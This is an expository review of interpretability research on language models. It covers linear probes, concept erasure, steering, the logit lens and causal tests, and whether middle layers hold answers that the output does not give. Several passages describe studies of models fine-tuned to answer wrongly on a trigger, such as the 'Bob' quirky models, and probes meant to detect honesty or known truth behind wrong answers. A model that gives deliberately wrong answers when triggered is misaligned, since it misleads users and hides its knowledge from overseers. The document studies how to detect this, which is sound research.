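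In BERT, both word meaning and grammar contributed, and grammar still contributed when the regression already included a fastText vector for each word. This is evidence against the idea that probes find grammar only because it correlates with vocabulary. It isn't conclusive, because fastText vectors represent words imperfectly, and grammatical features could supply some of the missing word information.

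A feature's measured contribution also depends on how many numbers describe it. When Shen and colleagues compressed the fastText vectors from 100 numbers to 25 for the basic speech model, the vectors kept only 57% of their measured contribution. They therefore trust comparisons of one feature across models more than rankings of different features within one model.

The Encoding Probe, like cosine similarity, gives little weight to low-variance directions, so a low score for "wife" versus "brother" would not mean that the distinction is missing.

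### When the wording or the data change

Held-out examples from the same dataset share its typical phrasing, length and subject matter, so a probe that learns these can score well on them and still fail elsewhere. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) looked for a direction that signals honesty in models fine-tuned to give wrong answers. On questions in their original wording, the direction had an AUC of at least 0.9997 in all five model architectures. On paraphrases of 106 held-out questions, the AUC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely above guessing. Replacing a few words lowered the AUC about as much as restructuring the question or translating it into another language and back.

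The drop is often smaller, and it depends on what changes. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to detect false medical statements in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters:

| Change from the training data | Average loss of AUC |
|---|---|
| Different medical specialty | about 0.03 |
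| Different writing style | about 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, another medical exam dataset | 0.21 |

Question format didn't explain the losses on new datasets. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probes pick up the structure of their dataset as well as medical knowledge. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also do poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations.

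Small, deliberate changes can reveal what a probe depends on. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested a label-free method that adds "Yes" and "No" to each statement and looks for a direction that gives the two versions opposite scores. They compared harmful statements with negated versions, then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Of the 16 models, those that had separated harmful from safe statements well scored worse after the replacement, as expected if the separation depended on the negation. The other models didn't show this decline.

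When a probe fails on new data, the model may still encode the concept there along another direction. Training a new probe on the new data tests for this. If the new probe succeeds, the information is present but the original direction doesn't capture it. If the new probe also fails, the information may be absent or in a form that this type of probe can't detect.

### A test for the "wife" and "brother" projection

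A convincing test of Wind's projection could start with 1,000 varied words, each a single token. The researcher would hold out 200 of them, including "wife" and "brother", and keep related forms such as "brother" and "brothers" on the same side of the split. The test would then measure how well the projected similarities correlate with the similarities between the input embeddings across the 19,900 pairs of held-out words.

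A low average similarity isn't enough evidence, because a projection that scattered new words at random would also produce one. Random directions in 2,560 dimensions have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, not far from the 0.094 that Wind reports. With random scattering, however, the correlation would be about zero. Since the 19,900 pairs are drawn from only 200 words, they aren't independent evidence, and the researcher should also repeat the test with several different splits.

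The projection then needs to be compared with two baselines. One is an identical network trained on shuffled targets, where each training word gets another word's embedding. The other subtracts the mean hidden state of the training words. Both may correlate somewhat with the embeddings, because hidden states can preserve part of the embeddings' arrangement, and removing the shared component makes that arrangement easier to detect. To show that it learned something general from training, the projection must correlate with the embeddings more strongly than both baselines do on the unseen words.

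The first token's state in Qwen3-4B is nearly constant, so a projection trained on isolated words may have adapted to an unusual position. The next step would therefore be to put the unseen words into sentences such as "Yesterday my wife called", using sentence patterns also absent from training.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The network fits shuffled targets as well as real ones in training | The fit on training words is no evidence about the model |
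| The projection fails on unseen words | It memorised its training words, though a simpler map might still generalise |
| It does no better on unseen words than mean subtraction | The distinction is recoverable, but the projection adds nothing |
| It beats mean subtraction and the shuffled version on unseen words | Hidden states encode word identity in a regular way that the projection has learned |
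| It works on isolated words but not in sentences | It depends on the position or context of its training examples |

The researcher should then repeat the whole procedure, including training, on a second model. Qwen3-8B would be a good choice because it has separate input and output matrices, while Qwen3-4B uses one matrix for both. If the projection generalised only in Qwen3-4B, the shared matrix would be one possible reason. If it generalised in both, the result would be less likely to be specific to one model.

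Another comparison would test the projection on a copy of Qwen3-4B that keeps its embeddings but has random weights in its layers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so some of the input embedding may remain in the copy's hidden states. If the projection worked equally well on the copy, it would be recovering the distinction from the input embedding rather than from anything the trained layers added.

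## Does the model itself use what the probe reads?

The prompts "My wife is" and "My brother is" differ in one word. Since Qwen3-4B continues them differently, it must use the distinction somewhere between its input and its output. But it may not use the part of the hidden state that a probe or projection relies on.

Suppose "wife" has the hidden state (5, 1, 1) and "brother" has (5, −1, −1), and the later layers respond only to the second coordinate. A probe that relies on the third coordinate would be right every time, even on new sentences. Setting that coordinate to zero would ruin the probe but leave the model's output unchanged. High accuracy on held-out data can't reveal this, because the second and third coordinates contain the same information. A researcher has to change the hidden state and measure the effect on the output to find out which coordinate the model uses.

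### Properties that a model encodes without needing them

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task in which a particular property couldn't help, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one experiment, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and was useless for the task. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on equally large random samples of the original data, where tense varied. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and likewise for the object.

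The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of the models, an LSTM (an older kind of network that processes words in sequence). Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probe's training and test sentences used different words to reveal each property, so the probe couldn't have memorised them. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and her co-authors started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense dropped to a little over 60%, but was still about the same whether or not tense had varied in the models' training data.

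They also built an artificial task with strings of the letters "a" and "b", where the answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in half the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Models with smaller hidden states retained less information about the "c".

These models were much smaller than current language models, and each had one narrow task. A language model has to predict all kinds of text, so most properties are useful to it somewhere. The more realistic concern is that a property may matter for some predictions but not for the one a researcher is studying.

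### Removing a concept

If a model relies on a concept, deleting it from the hidden states should change the model's predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applies this test by removing a property, such as a word's part of speech, and passing the edited state to the layer that predicts words. The results show that a property can be easy to probe without being important to the model's predictions.

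After we delete the direction that one probe uses, a second probe could still read the distinction from another direction, such as the second coordinate in the example above. Iterative nullspace projection therefore deletes a probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until new probes can't recover the distinction. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) contrasts such methods, which aim to make a predictor fail, with methods that work directly from covariances.

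*LEACE* (2023) belongs to the second group. If the average hidden state is the same for every class, no linear probe trained in the usual way can do better than one that ignores the state. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the states:

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(h-\mu)$$

As in whitening, $\mu$ is the mean hidden state and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The plus sign marks a version of the inverse that skips directions with no variance. After whitening, $P$ picks out the directions along which the class averages differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a concept with two classes has at most one such direction.

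If "wife" and "brother" are equally common in the earlier example, LEACE turns both (5, 1, 1) and (5, −1, −1) into (5, 0, 0). One direction is enough to remove both copies of the distinction because the copies vary together. When the label of every state is known, an even simpler method is to subtract the average of its class from each state and add the overall average.

LEACE can leave nonlinear information intact. In the example of texts about food and countries, those that mention a country lie at −1 and 1, and the others lie at −3 and 3. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would change nothing, and a small neural network could still detect countries. Later layers of a language model also contain small neural networks, so they might still use a concept after LEACE has made it undetectable to every linear probe.

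Even a linear score can sometimes remain informative. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that equal class averages don't guarantee an AUC of 0.5. Suppose one class always scores 0, while the other scores −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both classes average 0, but a random member of the first outscores a random member of the second two-thirds of the time, so the AUC is 0.67.

Removing a direction can also delete too much. A direction fitted only to "wife" and "brother" would include gender, so if removing it changed how often the model chose "she", we could conclude nothing about family relations. A method called SPLINCE erases one concept while preserving the states' covariance with another label, such as gender. It needs data in which the two vary separately, for example sentences that also mention husbands and sisters.

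A drop in performance is also hard to interpret because a model can depend on a coordinate that is the same for every word and so can't distinguish concepts. Roh and colleagues reduced Qwen3-8B to guessing on an exam by zeroing single coordinates. Removing random directions of similar size would show how much damage to expect from any edit. Ravichander and her co-authors regard unchanged performance as more informative than a drop. If a model performs just as well after a property is removed, it didn't need the property for that task. This conclusion holds only if the property was removed everywhere the model could find it, including at other token positions that attention can draw on.

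### Adding a direction and predicting when it will work

In the reverse test, called steering, a researcher adds a direction to the hidden state, often the difference between two class averages, and checks whether the output shifts as expected.

Steering works for some concepts and layers but not others. Billa proposed predicting this with the logit lens, in a set of measurements called the Linear Accessibility Profile. The main one is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next token first. Billa compared it with the accuracy of a small trained network $f_\theta$ that adjusts the hidden state before the final normalisation and unembedding:

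$$\hat h_\ell = h_\ell + f_\theta(h_\ell)$$

The network had 512 hidden units and was trained on 80% of the prompts. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered from 0. It shows each readout at its best layer.

| Type of prompt | Model's own accuracy | Logit lens | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,") | 77.8% | 71.1% | 95.4% |
| Arithmetic ("2 + 5 =") | 65.7% | 68.6% | 90.4% |
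| Word changes ("The opposite of hot is") | 62.3% | 51.2% | 64.7% |
| Analogies ("hot is to cold as big is to") | 71.6% | 45.1% | 62.9% |
| Geography ("Paris is the capital of") | 60.1% | 28.0% | 100% |

The difference was even larger in the early layers. For sequences, the trained network reached 91% at layer 5, while the logit lens scored zero until layer 18. Billa concludes that the model encodes the answers nonlinearly before it aligns them with its output.

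The failure of the logit lens doesn't show that the encoding is nonlinear, because the lens tests only one linear map, the unembedding. Suppose the unembedding rows for "Thursday" and "Friday" are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but an early layer represents the two answers as (0, 1) and (0, −1). The lens gives both tokens a score of 0 in both cases because the encoding is misaligned with the unembedding, but a linear probe with weights (0, 1) separates the two answers perfectly.

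Billa's results suggest that misalignment accounts for part of the gap. The tuned lens, which corrects each layer with a linear map and a constant, raised accuracy on geography at layer 22 from 26% to 70%. With it, answers emerged two to five layers earlier, but part of the gap remained. However, the tuned lens learns to match the model's final predictions on general text, whereas the small network learned the answers to this type of prompt. The results still lack a comparison between the network and a linear map trained on the same prompts and answers.

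Billa also trained a linear probe, using logistic regression. Its cross-validated accuracy was above 93% at every layer, including those where the logit lens scored zero. But the probe seems to have only separated prompts with one chosen answer from all the others, which is easier than the logit lens's task, so its accuracy is not strong evidence for linear encoding. For sequences, the chosen answer was "November", which was correct for 10 of the 433 prompts. A probe that always answered "not November" would be right 97.7% of the time.

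The trained network may also have computed some answers itself. It got every geography answer right, while the model got only 60.1% right. For sequences, it could have learned from its training examples that Thursday follows Wednesday. It would then only need to recognise "Wednesday" in the hidden state, which is already possible in the first few layers. A control task in which each day had an arbitrary successor would show how much the network could learn this way.

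### How well the logit lens predicted steering

To compare concepts fairly, Billa built 25 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" or "Asia", using the same templates within each set. On these sets, the logit lens's peak accuracy correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. An earlier comparison of more varied sets had found no significant relationship between the two. For continents in Gemma-2-2B, the lens reached a peak accuracy of 41%, and steering raised the target answer's probability by up to 20 percentage points. Both figures were zero for "ancient" and "modern".

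Sets like the last one strengthen the correlation because they score near zero on both measures. Among sets where the lens was right more than 10% of the time, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. It stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in two Qwen models and one Llama model, but each of these figures comes from at most 14 sets.

The lens was also much better than the logistic probe for choosing which layer of Gemma-2-2B to steer. The table shows how many percentage points steering at the layer chosen with each method added to the target answer's probability. Billa excluded the final layer when choosing with the lens because the lens's scores there were unreliable.

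| Type of prompt | Best possible layer | Chosen by logit lens | Chosen by logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 13.0 | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Geography | 8.4 | 8.4 | 3.4 |

The probe was accurate at every layer, so tiny differences in its score determined which layer was chosen. Those differences had little to do with whether adding a direction would affect the later layers.

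If we ignore normalisation and the layers in between, adding a direction $d$ changes the token scores by $W_U d$. Steering therefore works best when $d$ points towards the target token's unembedding row. The logit lens succeeds because it measures how well a layer's states align with those rows. When Billa contrasted even and odd numbers, the lens was right for 27% of prompts, but the steering direction aligned so poorly with "odd" that over 13,000 tokens ranked above it, and steering had almost no effect.

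Steering can succeed with a vector that the model never uses by itself. For example, adding a vector that points towards "Paris" can make the model write "Paris" whether or not the model normally uses that vector. Wind's memory system exploits this by adding an answer's unembedding row at layer 35. Failed steering doesn't prove that the model ignores a concept, either. Billa turned "Big Ben is located in" into a sentence about Paris by steering Gemma-2-2B at layer 22, but the same method did nothing at layer 13. The later layers may need the location in another form or at another token position.

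### Editing a concept's place in a hierarchy

Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the directions they used to recover concept hierarchies could change a model's predictions. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they edited the hidden state of "Paris" by subtracting the direction for things in France and adding the one for things in Germany. At every layer, the edit was

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\lVert h\rVert\,(v_{\text{Germany}} - v_{\text{France}})$$

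where $\beta$ sets the strength. They counted an edit as successful if "Germany" became more likely than "France". This is a fairly lenient criterion, because an edit that only suppressed "France" could also meet it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the edits changed the prediction for 57% of organisations and 65% of people, although the same directions identified the right parent for 93% and 89%. One edit changed the prediction for Hank Aaron from baseball player to soccer player, but another failed to change LeBron James to a tennis player. Directions from an ordinary linear classifier changed predictions less often in every domain, and only 32% of the time for people.

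The gap between reading and steering was larger in some models than in others, which readability alone would not have predicted. On the same examples of organisms, Llama 3.2 3B scored 90% for identifying the parent and 65% for changing it. Qwen3 14B scored 80% and 12%, even though Sakata and colleagues chose the settings separately for each model.

The hierarchy directions probably steer better than the classifier's because Sakata and colleagues derived them from the model's own step from child to parent, while a classifier can use any difference between the groups.

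### What a model can report and reason with

The Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also takes its directions from the model's computation, but it has one for every token in the vocabulary. These directions are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, where $J_\ell$ is the matrix the lens uses to correct layer $\ell$. Each direction makes the model more likely to produce its token now or later.

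Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. The researchers define the J-space as all the positively weighted sums of a small number of token directions, usually no more than 25. The part of a hidden state inside the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the J-space's contents to the thoughts that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

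To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped one concept for another inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked high in the lens's readings of the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is better evidence of use than steering a model to write "ant", because the model has to work out the number of legs from the inserted concept.

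Swapping the concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the ant direction already contains some of the answer "6", since both swaps should then work at the same depth.

The most relevant experiments for probes split a concept's direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it. In the first, the model thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers derived each item's direction from the model's average state when asked about that item. In the second, they built a simple probe for the unspoken step in two-step questions like the one about the spider. They averaged the hidden states over varied prompts that implied the same concept, then subtracted the average over all concepts.

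| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers | Answer to the two-step question changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| The token directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Only the part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Only the part outside | 5% | 28% |
| Only the part outside, with the relevant J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only about 6% to 7% of the variance of the first kind of direction, and typically 10% to 15% of the second, but it accounted for most of the effect on the answer. The last row suggests that the part outside the J-space affected the answer mainly by causing later layers to put the concept back into the J-space. A probe can therefore identify a concept correctly even if most of its direction has little effect on the answer.

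But the model still uses information outside the J-space. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

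In another experiment, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place even though no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the directions for numbers didn't change the breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model used the line length in both tasks, but it used it through the J-space only when answering the question.

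A probe that finds information outside the J-space may have found something the model uses for routine predictions, something it could bring into the J-space when needed, or something it doesn't use at all. Finding out which requires testing several behaviours. An edit to the family relation may change the model's answer to "Who called?" even if it doesn't affect whether the model can continue a story fluently.

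Comparing the J-space with the rest of the hidden state is also somewhat circular. The researchers chose its directions for their average effect on the output, so we should expect them to change what the model writes. This objection applies less to the swaps of unspoken steps than to the swaps of the answer itself. The lens also covers only concepts with single-token names. A concept with a longer name, such as "prompt injection", may lie partly outside the J-space even if the model can report it and reason with it.

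### Why causal tests need limits too

Even if using a trained map changes the model's output, the map itself may have learned the distinction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm.

One example uses the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". A simple algorithm could record whether the second sentence begins with the first or second name, then choose the other one. To test whether a model uses this algorithm, a researcher trains a reversible map that turns each hidden state into new coordinates and reserves some of them for this record. The researcher copies those coordinates from one prompt's hidden state into another's, reverses the map, and lets the model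 continue. If the answer changes as the algorithm predicts, the intervention counts as a success.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, it can make almost any algorithm fit almost any network. The proof assumes that different inputs have different hidden states at every layer, so the map can treat each prompt as a separate case, like a lookup table. The proof also assumes that every possible output has some hidden state that produces it. If the algorithm outputs "Kristi" after a swap, the map can send the new coordinates to a state that makes the network output "Kristi".

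The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues supports the first assumption for ordinary language models. Injectivity, which keeps "wife" and "brother" distinguishable, therefore also allows an unrestricted map to pass a causal test by brute force.

Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Interventions using these maps succeeded almost every time, even in models with random weights that couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their success rose as the model trained, roughly in line with its own performance. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so a linear map may also learn part of the task.

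The flexible maps failed when the test prompts contained names not seen in training. Testing on new words, comparing with an untrained model and limiting the map's complexity therefore help here, as they do with ordinary probes. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only when there is reason to believe the model represents the feature linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh accuracy against complexity, and there is no agreed rule for doing so.

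### Testing the family relation in Qwen3-4B

A first causal test in Qwen3-4B could avoid trained maps. The prompts "My wife and I got" and "My sister and I got" differ in family relation but not in gender, and the first makes "married" a much more likely next word. A researcher could run both prompts and, at one layer, replace the hidden state at "wife" with the one at "sister". If "married" becomes less likely, the later layers still use the state at that position. If nothing changes, attention may already have copied the relevant information to later positions.

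The next step would be to replace only the component along a probe's direction. The probe should be trained on other sentences, including some about husbands and brothers so that it can't rely on gender. If this swap has much of the effect of replacing the whole state, and changes of the same size in random directions do not, the model uses the information along the probe's direction for this prediction. The researcher could repeat the test with other continuations, since the relation may affect the prediction of "married" but not the choice of verb tense.

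Wind's word-level projection is harder to test this way because it has no guaranteed inverse. Its ReLU can give different hidden states the same output, so a change to the projected vector doesn't correspond to a single change in the model. A second network could learn to convert projected vectors back into hidden states, but it might add the distinction itself. A linear projection trained on the same targets would be easier to test, if it also worked on unseen words.

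## Can a model's middle layers hold an answer that its output does not give?

A probe sometimes separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's output does. Suppose a model accepts "27 + 45 = 82" as correct, while a probe on its middle layers labels the sum false. The model may have computed that the sum is false and then overridden this result in later layers. Or the probe may have combined cues that the model never combines, such as the leading digits of the three numbers. The probe's accuracy is consistent with both explanations, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

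### Stopping early after misleading examples

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models texts to classify, each preceded by up to 40 labelled examples. In the misleading prompts, every example was mislabelled in a systematic way, so all sports articles might be labelled "business". They used the logit lens to read the model's prediction at each layer, which amounts to stopping the model early. Unlike a probe, the lens isn't trained on labels, so it can't have learned the task from them.

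The table shows average accuracy, as a percentage, across 14 datasets. "Stopped early" means stopped after layer 30 in GPT-2 XL, layer 16 in GPT-J and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX.

| Model | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, stopped early | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54.2 | 53.7 | 42.0 | 44.6 |
| GPT-J | 65.5 | 64.0 | 37.4 | 47.7 |
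| GPT-NeoX | 61.7 | 62.2 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

GPT-J gained 10 points from stopping early. The other two models gained less than 3, which is little more than the uncertainty in the figures. Even in GPT-J, the wrong examples had already lowered the score by 16 points by layer 16. Its middle layers therefore held a better answer than its output, but not the answer it would have given without the wrong examples.

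Removing parts of the model gives evidence that later layers override this better answer. Disabling only GPT-J's attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy to 47.6%, almost as much as disabling those layers entirely. Disabling only the multilayer perceptrons in those layers raised it to just 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. Removing five such heads narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and misleading prompts by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads barely helped. They had chosen the five heads using a separate toy dataset, so the result is unlikely to come from picking heads that happened to suit the test data. At least in GPT-J, specific late components copy the wrong label into the prediction.

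### Models trained to answer wrongly for "Bob"

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models, eight on each of 12 datasets. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob", so its wrong answers were known in advance. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts "27 + 45 = 82".

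They trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. With Alice, the correct answer and the model's answer coincide, so a probe could learn to predict either. With Bob they come apart. To score the probes, Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a weak and a strong reference probe each one recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{weak}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{strong}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{weak}}}$$

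The weak reference learned Bob's labels from the final layer in Bob's prompts, and the strong one learned the true labels from the final layer in Alice's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. It still recovered 75% when it was trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones, where its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the weak reference and 0.87 for the strong one.

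These results come from fairly early layers, because Mallen and colleagues used the first layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on Alice's prompts. In later layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes followed the model's wrong answers for Bob. The truth was still recoverable, since a new probe trained with correct labels on Bob's final-layer states reached an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice. But a probe trained only on Alice's prompts could pick up the direction for the model's answer instead of the one for the truth.

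*Not Just RLHF* (2026) studied social pressure using a probe trained to identify the correct one of four options from final-layer states in ordinary prompts. When a simulated jury backed a wrong answer and its verdict was presented as a tool's output, the probe's accuracy fell to as little as 0.5%. A probe that had lost the signal would score about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, so this probe was probably tracking the answer the model was about to give.

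Some of Mallen and colleagues' tasks make it easy for the model to keep the true answer in its hidden states. Bob's addition rule depends on the true sum, so the model needs that sum to give Bob's wrong answer. The name also comes after the sum in the prompt, so the hidden states at the numbers can't depend on the name. The dataset on whether one sentence implies another is a harder test, because the name comes first and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not". Yet in the test on hard questions, the best method recovered 86% of the gap on this dataset, compared with 81% for addition.

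This is good evidence that the models represented the truth even when producing the wrong answer didn't require it. "Override" may still be too strong a word, because fine-tuning could have taught the models to follow Bob's rule directly, without using the truth. The same fine-tuning also rewarded correct answers for Alice, which favored continuing to compute them.

### Error signals at the answer tokens

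*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) studied mistakes that models make without being trained to make them. It collected free-form answers from four models to questions from ten datasets and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. The signal was strongest at the answer's tokens, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For the instruction-tuned models, the table compares the probes' AUCs with those of an output-based method that uses the lowest score among the answer's tokens.

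| Model and dataset | Output scores at the answer | Probe at the last token | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

A probe can predict errors by detecting that a question is hard, without evaluating any answer. On trivia, a probe reached 0.76 at the end of the question, before Mistral had written anything. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this early signal is found only in the model's own hidden states. They predicted one model's success from the hidden states of a different model that had read the same question. This worked as well as using the model's own states in maths, and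 for two of the three models in factual tasks.

That could be because models tend to succeed on the same questions, as they did about 80% of the time on facts. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own states had an advantage over the other model's of about 5% for facts and none for maths. At the end of a question, a probe apparently reads mostly the question's difficulty, which any similar model can detect, along with a small signal specific to that model when it has to recall a fact.

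The signal in the middle layers may reflect whether the model is recalling associations with the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated factual errors by how strongly they depended on the subject of the question. They measured this dependence by blocking attention to the subject's name and recording how much the output changed. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", for example, is drawing on a strong but wrong association with the subject. In Llama 3, detection methods reached AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for errors with little dependence on the subject, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors like "Chicago". There was little sign that the model internally represented this second kind of answer as false.

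The probes' weak transfer between tasks supports the same conclusion. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Most scored above 0.5, but they rarely beat the output scores except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Even this measure was generous, because it counted a signal that had reversed direction as transfer. Probes that read a single internal representation of truth should have transferred better than this. The results are about what we would expect if the probes read a mixture of cues specific to each task.

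Another of their experiments is harder to explain by the difficulty of the questions. They sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose one. For some types of error, including cases where Mistral usually answered incorrectly, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. A question's difficulty is the same for all of its answers, so the probe must have used something about the answers themselves.

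The information about correctness that a probe finds in hidden states may also be visible in the written answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the written answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Short trivia answers offer fewer such clues, so the result doesn't refute Orgad and colleagues, but it shows that claims like theirs need to be compared with a baseline that uses only the written answer.

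### Hidden knowledge as better ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compare answers to the same question by design. They take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and define knowledge of a question $q$ under a scoring method $S$ as

$$K_S(q) = \frac{\text{pairs in which } S \text{ scores the correct answer higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its internal states gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities. For example, Gemma had six candidate answers for the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus. Two were correct, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and pairing each with the four wrong answers gives eight pairs. Gemma's probability of generating each answer was higher for the correct answer in three pairs, while a probe scored the correct answer higher in all eight.

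The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. The internal score came from a linear probe. The three output scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the model had to check the answer. The probe beat the last of these, the best output score, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, with Mistral 7B in between.

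For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe can't simply have been measuring the model's probability of generating the answer, which was extremely low. It could have detected that these answers came from a database and not from the model, but it was trained only on the model's own answers, so it wasn't trained to favour answers in the database's form.

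The gain was small in practice. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest output probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to sets of samples that lacked it, choosing with the probe gave 32.0%.

### How much of the gap needs internal access?

Villuri and colleagues argue that much of what looks like hidden knowledge is already present in the model's output scores. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were false, and the model answered "YES" to all of them. A linear probe still separated true from false conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even on types of argument that were not in the probe's training data.

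The margin, meaning the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO", already had an AUC of 0.887. The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero, and here it always was. If true conclusions have margins near 4 and false ones near 2, for example, the model accepts both, but a threshold of 3 separates them. Fitting a threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to about the same level, mainly by moving the margins closer to zero. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the probe had an AUC of 0.989 and the margin 0.980, so reading the hidden states added almost nothing.

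The probe also used cues other than logical validity. Without the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, so many false conclusions must have looked implausible by themselves. But some false conclusions used the same words and only swapped who did what. On these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the model did compute something about validity.

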